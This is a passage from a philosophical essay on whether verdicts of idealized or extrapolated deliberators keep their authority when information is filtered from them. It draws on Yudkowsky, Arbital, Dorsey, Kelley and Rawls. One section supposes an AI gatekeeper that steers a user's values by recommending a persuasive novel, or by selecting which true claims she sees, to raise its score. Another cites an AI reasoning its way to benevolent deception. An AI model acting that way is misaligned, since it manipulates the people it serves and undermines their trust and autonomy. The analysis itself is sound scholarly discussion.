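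Even an honest judge may find the answer far from obvious. Yudkowsky imagines a judge who sees weeping parents whose babies the system has turned into something other than human children, and who also reads wise philosophical justifications for the change. The judge has to weigh the parents' grief against arguments that may be better than any he has heard, or may only seem so.

Repeated attempts weaken the check further. Yudkowsky would allow about three, and calculates that choosing among three results gives the programmers 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3). Sixteen results would give them 4 bits, and they could probably find one that suited them. Arbital adds that after a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

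A long run of rejections should make the programmers less confident in the design that finally passes, because it suggests that good designs are rare. Suppose the judge approves every good design and rejects 80 percent of the bad ones. If half the designs are good, one in six of those he approves will be bad. If only one in a hundred is good, about 95 percent of those he approves will be bad.

Arbital proposes a more elaborate check for the possibility that most people would be selfish even after extrapolation. The system first extrapolates everyone on Earth, then separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project and gives them a single vote for or against the first result. If they reject it, the system extrapolates everyone again but leaves out any way of deciding that would disregard others if given unchecked power. The contributors then vote once more, and if they reject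 this result, the system shuts down.

The contributors' extrapolated selves can understand the result far better than a present-day judge could. But they have been through an extrapolation too, so if the egoist novel converts everyone who reads it, they will vote as egoists and approve the first result. A present-day judge hasn't read the novel, so he might notice the problem, but he might also reject a future that was merely strange.

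The check includes its own filter. If any extrapolated person worries about the coming vote, the system deletes the worry so that she can't adjust her wishes to influence the vote. A fully informed person would know about the vote, but somebody has decided that she shouldn't think about it, even though the deletion seems harmless enough.

### An AI system that chooses what people hear

One advantage of having an AI system select what real people read and hear is that it could presumably process the egoist novel without becoming an egoist. Some of Bostrom's hazards depend on how human brains happen to work, and a different sort of mind might be immune to them. But a system that didn't respond to the novel as human readers do would have to predict the book's effects from what happened to earlier readers. Even a perfect prediction that the altruist would become an egoist wouldn't settle whether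 that change counted as corruption.

The system might also benefit from changing people. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studies artificial agents that learn their values over time. Such an agent already has some values while it is learning others, so it may have a reason to influence what it learns. Armstrong works out when this is a problem for certain types of agent and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

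A gatekeeper that tries to satisfy people's wishes can have a similar incentive. Suppose its designers score it by how well people get what they end up wanting. The altruist wants to open her legal clinic, which has a 30 percent chance of success. If she read the egoist novel, she would want to sail around the world instead, which has a 90 percent chance. Success at either earns the system 10 points, so its expected score is 3 if it leaves her alone and 9 if it recommends the novel. It will therefore recommend the novel, although nobody designed it to promote egoism and it has told her nothing false.

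The designers could make the system indifferent by deducting 6 points whenever it changes her wishes in this way. It would then expect 3 points whatever it recommended. This removes its incentive to change her but gives it no reason to protect her, and it might recommend the novel because that came next on the list. It would also have no more reason to show the slaveholder the case for abolition than to hide it.

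If the designers score the system by what people want at the outset, it will withhold the novel, but also the case for abolition. If they instead tell it to allow only the changes that people would endorse, they still have to choose whether to count people's endorsement before the change or after it.

The persuasion experiments give some idea of how much power such a gatekeeper would have, since true claims seemed to persuade people about as well as false ones. A system that never lied could still choose which true claims a person saw, how many supported each side, and in what order they appeared. People might notice an AI arguing with them about housing policy, but they would be less likely to notice one leaving out an article on rents.

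Yudkowsky's proposed machine would itself withhold information from people. He guesses that arguing with them, or even showing them its reasoning, would hurt them. He wants people to invent their own philosophies, and fears that they would otherwise ask their extrapolated volitions for everything. He therefore wants the machine to "shut up and help". He separately suggests that any rules it set for the world should be few and simple enough for people to learn and understand. People could then see what the machine had done, but with its reasoning hidden, they would have less chance of finding a mistake in it.

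Outsiders could check a gatekeeper if it kept a record of what it withheld. Suppose it withholds a million items a year and auditors read a random thousand. If 5 percent of the exclusions are mistakes, the auditors should find about fifty, enough to reveal a problem. But they will also have read about 950 items that the system was right to withhold, and this may change what they count as a mistake. Giving each auditor only a few items would help with hazards that build up slowly, such as the excess of history that worried Nietzsche, but not with a novel that can change a reader's judgment in a single reading.

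Having several independent gatekeepers would probably help more. A reader who suspects that her newspaper is leaving things out can buy another one, and the two newspapers have an interest in pointing out each other's omissions. If everyone relied on the same system and it excluded an argument by mistake, there might be nobody who had heard the argument and could complain that it was missing. But an item that really is dangerous needs to get past only one gatekeeper, and its readers can then tell everyone else.

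Yudkowsky thinks a friend shouldn't act on a guess about what Fred would want beyond the point where Fred would readily agree. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his answer. Yudkowsky allows exceptions, such as parents with their children, and thinks very powerful machines call for different precautions. Between people, the rule gives Fred some protection from anyone who claims to know his mind better than he does. A gatekeeper that withholds the argument removes that protection, because Fred can't reject an argument he has never heard.

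## The authority of a filtered verdict

If the civil servant's idealized self advises him to refuse bribes only because somebody kept her from learning about the lake house, he may wonder why he should listen to her. An idealized deliberator has authority if her verdict settles what the actual person should value, or what others should do on his behalf. Whether a filter removes that authority depends on where the filter came from.

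### Where the authority comes from

The most obvious reason to listen to an idealized deliberator is that she makes no factual mistakes. Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin. It is actually petrol, and if he knew that, he would leave it alone. Many filters do little harm to this kind of authority. The civil servant's deliberator still knows what bribes can buy and what happens to officials who take them, even if she hasn't dwelt on the view from the jetty. But a deliberator whose filter hid the fact that the glass contained petrol would be no better a guide than the man himself.

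The idealized deliberator may also have authority because she has nothing left to learn, which was the appeal of letting her learn everything. Even a very small filter removes this source of authority, because it leaves something she doesn't know. A theorist could reply that she has nothing *relevant* left to learn, but the civil servant will ask how a truth that would have changed her mind could be irrelevant.

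Finally, the idealized deliberator reasons by the actual person's own standards. A filter can strengthen this claim. If he has always distrusted the decisions he makes while daydreaming, a deliberator who doesn't daydream follows his standards better than one who does. But if an engineer adds the same filter without asking him, the deliberator reasons partly by the engineer's standards.

These sources of authority can conflict. The man who wants his idealized self to avoid learning anything that threatens his religion would get a deliberator who followed his standards but might be wrong about a great deal.

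### The truth that would have changed her mind

When a filter changes the verdict, the deliberator reaches the new verdict only because she doesn't know something or hasn't fully taken it in. The civil servant can then ask why a verdict that depends on her ignorance should have authority over him. A filter that doesn't change the verdict is unnecessary, so any filter worth arguing about is open to this objection.

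We wouldn't accept such advice from anyone else. Suppose a financial adviser tells a client to buy shares in a company, but mentions that he skipped the last page of its accounts because reading it would have made him advise against buying. The client would find another adviser, or at least read that page before deciding.

But the fact that something would have reversed a verdict isn't enough to discredit it. Some drug or blow to the head would have changed almost any verdict. The adviser might also have said the opposite after a bottle of whisky, but that gives his client no reason to doubt the advice he gave sober. If the lake house would have changed the deliberator's mind in the way that whisky does, the change would have carried no weight.

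The civil servant can fairly reply that whisky isn't a truth. But flashing lights and long daydreams can affect a person apart from anything they teach her, so a true picture might still affect the deliberator as whisky would. To win the argument, he has to show that the lake house would have taught her something, and the filter's designer has to show that it would have damaged her. Neither can do this without a standard for what counts as damage. Until they have one, a slaveholder can defend his own filter in the same words, saying that the case for abolition would only have addled his deliberator.

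It seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the designer, since most truths inform people and very few impair them as whisky does. She can sometimes meet that burden without taking a position on values. For example, if deliberators who picture the lake house for a month can no longer add or remember what they decided the day before, something has plainly gone wrong with them. Readers of the egoist novel can still do both, so anyone who wants to exclude the novel still bears the burden of proof.

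The designer could at least tell the civil servant what she left out. He already knows that lake houses exist, and he may decide he doesn't mind having an adviser who hasn't dwelt on one. A verdict he still accepts after hearing the filter described has a stronger claim to authority than one he accepts only because he thinks there was no filter. But his acceptance doesn't settle whether the missing item would have damaged the adviser, because he may be wrong about that too.

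### Ignorance that people accept

People sometimes trust a judgment more because the person making it didn't know something. In many courts, for example, jurors don't usually hear about a defendant's earlier convictions. These may well be evidence of guilt, but jurors may give them too much weight.

Suppose the other evidence in a burglary trial makes guilt and innocence equally likely, and an earlier conviction, properly weighed, would raise the chance of guilt to 67 percent. If jurors who heard about the conviction would jump to 91 percent, hiding it makes them more accurate, because it keeps them at 50, which is closer to 67. If they would go only to 75 percent, hiding it makes them less accurate. We can judge a rule that hides the conviction only by comparing the jurors' estimates with the correct figure of 67. The designer of a filter for the civil servant has no such figure for how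 much the civil servant should value a lake house, at least on the constitutive view.

Blinded drug trials have a similar purpose. Patients who know they are taking a new painkiller may report less pain even if it doesn't work, so the researchers tell neither the patients nor their doctors who is getting it. When the researchers later reveal who took what, the reported pain scores don't change. A deliberator's verdict is less secure, because she may change her mind if she sees the lake house after advising against the bribe. We would then have to decide again which of her opinions counts.

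John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) provides the closest parallel. Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents or values. Suppose a woman agrees behind the veil to heavy taxes on large fortunes, then discovers that she is rich. She can truthfully say that she would have chosen differently if she had known. A defender of Rawls can answer that this knowledge would have changed her choice by letting her favor herself, and that principles chosen that way would be unfair.

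The civil servant's designer would like to give this kind of answer. It works for Rawls because the purpose of the exercise, fairness between people, was settled before anyone chose anything. But the woman can't use his veil to find out what she values, because it hides her values from her.

The defense from accepted ignorance therefore depends on whether deliberation about values also has a purpose fixed in advance. On the tracking view it does, because the deliberator is trying to get the values right, much as jurors try to get the facts right. On the constitutive view, some of a person's decisions still have such a purpose. The civil servant's job is to assess applications on their merits, so it makes sense not to tell him which applicants have offered money, just as examiners mark papers without seeing the names. This justifies filtering what he learns when he assesses applications, but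 not when he considers how much his honesty should matter to him compared with a lake house.

### Finding out what someone already values

Another possible purpose is to find out what the person already values. Dale Dorsey gives idealization roughly this purpose. In *A Theory of Prudence*, Dorsey (2021) argues that we need to idealize a person's judgments to say what she actually values, but that her good should not be based on the values she would have after idealization. In the description of a talk on the subject, Dorsey says that critics and defenders of idealization have both gone wrong by overlooking how different these two purposes are.

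*The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism* (Kelley 2021) explains Dorsey's view that something is good for a person if she would believe it is good for her, once her beliefs about her own good were coherent and she had fully considered the relevant ways the thing might be. Someone might think that being a philosopher is good for him because he expects fame and fortune. If he would give up this belief after considering what philosophers' lives are like, then he doesn't really value being a philosopher. Considering the facts has shown that he misunderstood the life he thought he valued, but it hasn't given him new values.

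This would give the designer of a filter a purpose and a way to judge what counts as damage. A truth would be useful if it clarified for the deliberator what the person now values, but one that replaced those values would reveal nothing about them. If the egoist novel replaces the altruist's values, the reversal has no authority. Dorsey's test also limits what the altruist has to consider. To find out whether running a legal clinic would be good for her, she needs to know what running one might be like, but she doesn't need to read every persuasive book.

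As with Hubin's proposal that only actual wants have authority, it is hard to distinguish what someone already values from what learning has led him to value. Suppose the civil servant believes that an honest career is better for him than a lake house, and stops believing it after picturing the house in detail. Dorsey's test depends on what he believes after full consideration. If picturing the house counts as part of that consideration, the test implies that the house was good for him from the start.

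The test also covers only part of what a filter might affect. Kelley notes that Dorsey distinguishes valuing something as part of one's own good from valuing it in other ways, as one might value the healing of a stranger's broken leg. The altruist may value strangers' recovery without thinking it is good for her. She could use Dorsey's account to judge whether a life of helping them would benefit her, but not to judge how much she should care about them.

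Kelley's own objection concerns people who stop believing in well-being. Felicity takes a graduate seminar that convinces her that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She goes on to have a happy marriage, loving children, a successful career and a peaceful death at eighty-five. Mallory takes a similar seminar and ends up in a secret prison, where her captors torture her every day until she dies. Their beliefs are coherent, and we can suppose that they have considered everything relevant. On Dorsey's view, nothing after the seminar was good for Felicity, and presumably nothing was bad for Mallory either. Kelley finds this implausible because becoming convinced of a theory can't stop torture from being bad for someone.

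If the arguments in such seminars are bad, the deliberator's better reasoning should be enough to protect her without a filter. If they are good, a filter that keeps her away from the seminars hides a truth that would have changed her verdict on everything. Kelley argues that no plausible way of specifying the conditions would make Felicity believe that anything is good for her.

Dorsey's account is more helpful about changes that would make a person easier to satisfy. The altruist is more likely to succeed at sailing around the world than at opening a legal clinic, so she might be better off if the novel made her want to sail. Dorsey rejects "scoreism", the view that reasons of prudence depend on how well off a person is at a time. He thinks they depend on which particular things are good for her. On his view, then, being easier to satisfy as a sailor gives her no reason to read the novel.

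But this may rule out too much. A woman who has no interest in gardening may realize that she would come to value it if she tried it, without losing anything else she cares about. Taking it up looks prudent, but on Dorsey's view it is hard to see what prudential reason she could have to do so, because gardening isn't good for her yet. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, discusses the wider question of whether changing our desires to fit the world is as reasonable as changing the world to fit our desires, and calls preference change under-explored.

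### Verdicts that survive every filter

A theorist who can't defend any single filter could claim authority only for verdicts that hold under many reasonable filters. Suppose one version of the civil servant's deliberator has pictured the lake house, another has spent as long picturing the applicants he would cheat, and a third has pictured neither. If all three refuse the bribe, the civil servant can't complain that picturing the lake house would have changed the verdict, because the first version pictured it and still refused.

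Agreement among filters answers the objection only for truths that at least one of them admits. If one filter admits the egoist novel, the filters no longer agree about altruism, and if none does, the altruist can still ask about the missing truth. Agreement therefore gives the most secure authority to verdicts that the deliberator would still have reached after learning the disputed truths, and those verdicts didn't need a filter.

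The deliberators might vote instead, so that a few dissenters couldn't block everything. Take a woman who cares most about protecting the sea. Nine reasonable filters produce nine versions of her, who rank three careers as follows.

| Deliberators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sabotaging oil rigs | Marine biology | Green investment |
| 3 | Green investment | Marine biology | Sabotaging oil rigs |
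| 2 | Marine biology | Green investment | Sabotaging oil rigs |

If each deliberator votes only for her first choice, sabotage wins with four votes, although five of the nine rank it last. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, marine biology wins with 11 points, and the other two options get 8 each. Social choice theorists have good reasons for preferring some voting rules to others, but those reasons mostly concern fairness between voters. It isn't clear that hypothetical versions of one woman have any claim to fair treatment.

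Even if everyone accepted the rule, the result might not motivate her. Some of the deliberators may support marine biology because they love fish, and others because it is the least bad alternative to the career they really want for her. She could learn that marine biology had won and, without being irrational, feel no inclination to study it. This is awkward for theorists who idealized a person's own attitudes so that her good wouldn't be alien to her.

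On Dorsey's account, by contrast, the deliberators are meant to show what the woman values now, so agreement among them is evidence of her values, just as agreement among witnesses is evidence of what happened. Disagreement would suggest that some of the deliberators are unreliable, or that she has no settled values on the matter. But nine deliberators can also agree because their filters all left out the same thing, like witnesses who have all read the same newspaper.

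### Warnings and commands

A theorist could also give a filtered verdict more authority to prohibit actions than to require them. In Yudkowsky's proposal for AI, an extrapolated volition has less influence the greater its distance and its "spread", his term for unpredictability. He thinks both should weaken a "do this" verdict much faster than a "don't do that" verdict.

In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80 percent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

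The rule makes sense because a prohibition usually leaves more choices open than a command. If a woman has a thousand possible careers, forbidding one leaves 999, while commanding one leaves only that one. A corrupted deliberator can therefore do much less harm with a prohibition. People apply a similar rule to strangers. Most of us would stop if someone on the sidewalk shouted "stop", without asking about his judgment, but we wouldn't marry someone because a stranger told us to.

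A command is easy to phrase as a prohibition, as in "don't do anything except study marine biology." Yudkowsky avoids this problem by basing the agreement a verdict needs on how much of the future it rules out. A verdict needs less agreement the narrower the range of futures it would prevent, and more the narrower the range it would steer people into. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants the AI to leave the matter pending and call a programmer, or to shut down safely, instead of guessing.

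Under this rule, the civil servant's deliberator could probably tell him not to take bribes, although she has never pictured the lake house. Her warning leaves nearly all his other choices open, and he loses little by following it if she is wrong.

The drawback is that prohibitions tend to protect whatever already exists. A slaveholder's filtered deliberator might tell him not to free his slaves. This rules out only one course of action for him, but it keeps other people in slavery. Warnings can also add up. If fifty deliberators each independently forbid a random 5 percent of the thousand careers, about 77 remain. With two hundred deliberators, probably none would.

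Two deliberators can between them forbid every option a person has. The altruist's filtered self might forbid her to waste a year sailing, and the self who has read the novel might forbid her to waste it on a legal clinic. If those are her only options, she has to ignore one of the two selves, and the rule doesn't determine which.

A pedestrian who stops at the stranger's warning can then look up and see the bus. The civil servant can check some of his deliberator's reasons, but he can't check what she would have said about the lake house unless somebody shows it to her.

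Some proposals fix the prohibitions independently of the deliberator's verdict. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI should aim at, sets a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, on the grounds that almost any set of goals needs them to succeed. In its example, an AI concludes that idealized humanity would endorse some kind of benevolent deception. If the AI followed extrapolated volition alone, it would then deceive people, but with this floor it would not. Because the floor doesn't rest on the verdict, nobody can object that a hidden truth would have reversed it. Its defenders still have to justify it in some other way, and *Position* concedes that extrapolation doesn't guarantee honesty and lawfulness. A strict rule of honesty might also forbid some filters, particularly if the AI couldn't tell people what it was withholding.

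Dorsey's account changes which warnings the altruist should heed. Yudkowsky imagines our future selves calling out, "You're going to predictably regret that!" If a person would regret a choice because she misunderstood what she was choosing, as the man with the petrol did, her regret is evidence of what she values now. But if the altruist would regret her clinic only because the novel had made her an egoist, Dorsey's account gives her no reason to heed the warning.

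### Choosing an adviser

The weakest claim is that the deliberator only gives advice, which the actual person can take or leave. The civil servant can then take into account that one adviser has never pictured the lake house and that another has thought about little else for a month, much as a patient takes into account that a doctor hasn't seen her scans. He doesn't need a general standard of damage to do this, although he does have to decide whom to trust.

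In one version of this idea, he chooses a trustee from several idealized selves, all fully informed and consistent, who disagree about how he should live. None has a better claim to rule him than the others, so he should follow the advice of the one he would choose if he knew about them all. People do something like this when they pick a role model, or turn down a powerful job because they dislike the person they would have to become to succeed in it.

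The actual person gets the last word, even though his mistakes were the reason for idealizing, because his idealized selves have already corrected his mistakes of fact and logic. He is choosing only among the lives left after those corrections. His choice can still be bold. The woman who loves the sea might find that the most surprising of her possible selves is the one she has been looking for.

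This answer is less convincing when the advisers have been through different filters, because some then know more than others. The actual person would be choosing partly between levels of knowledge, without knowing what the better-informed adviser knows. The proposal also requires a definite fact about which adviser he would choose. If he would pick one on Monday and another on Friday, he is no better off than before.

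A more radical version holds that no hypothetical self has authority until the actual person grants it. Suppose he discovers that every reasonable idealization would make him cruel and power-hungry. This would be an alarming fact about him, but on this view it wouldn't oblige him to become cruel. He could decide to resist whatever in him leads that way.

Arguably, somebody has to choose in this way eventually. Suppose a woman believes that she should do whatever she would do if she knew everything. Now suppose the version of her who knows everything asks what she should do. According to the theory, she should do whatever she would do in exactly her position, which is what she is trying to decide. She can escape by choosing, and the theory will then count her choice as correct, but it doesn't help her choose. Theories based on desires avoid this loop, because people can find that they want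 something without having decided to want it.

Treating deliberators as advisers also explains why a person might trust some of them more than others. She might have great confidence in a version of herself who had endless patience and could visit any place or time but was no cleverer than she is, because she could imagine how that adviser thinks. If the adviser then spent ages altering her own mind and came back with values no human could understand, the person might still wish her well but feel no need to obey her.

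With this freedom, she may not be able to get the choice wrong. If a slaveholder listens to an abolitionist version of himself and then picks an adviser who approves of slavery, the abolitionist version can criticize him only by appealing to something else he cares about. Theorists turned to idealization partly because they wanted to say that people can be mistaken about what to value, and this freedom takes away most of their basis for saying so.

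Dorsey's account leaves more room for error in choosing an adviser. A person's actual values determine her good, so even an adviser she chose freely can leave her worse off by misunderstanding those values. This helps the altruist somewhat, since she could be wrong to trust an egoist adviser about her own good even if she found him charming. It helps little against the slaveholder, because his actual values may be the problem.

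Advice is also of limited use when the person can't weigh it. A surgeon with an unconscious patient can't wait for her to choose among her idealized selves. He has to decide which of them speaks for her, and he can't justify ignoring the others by saying that the verdicts were only advice.
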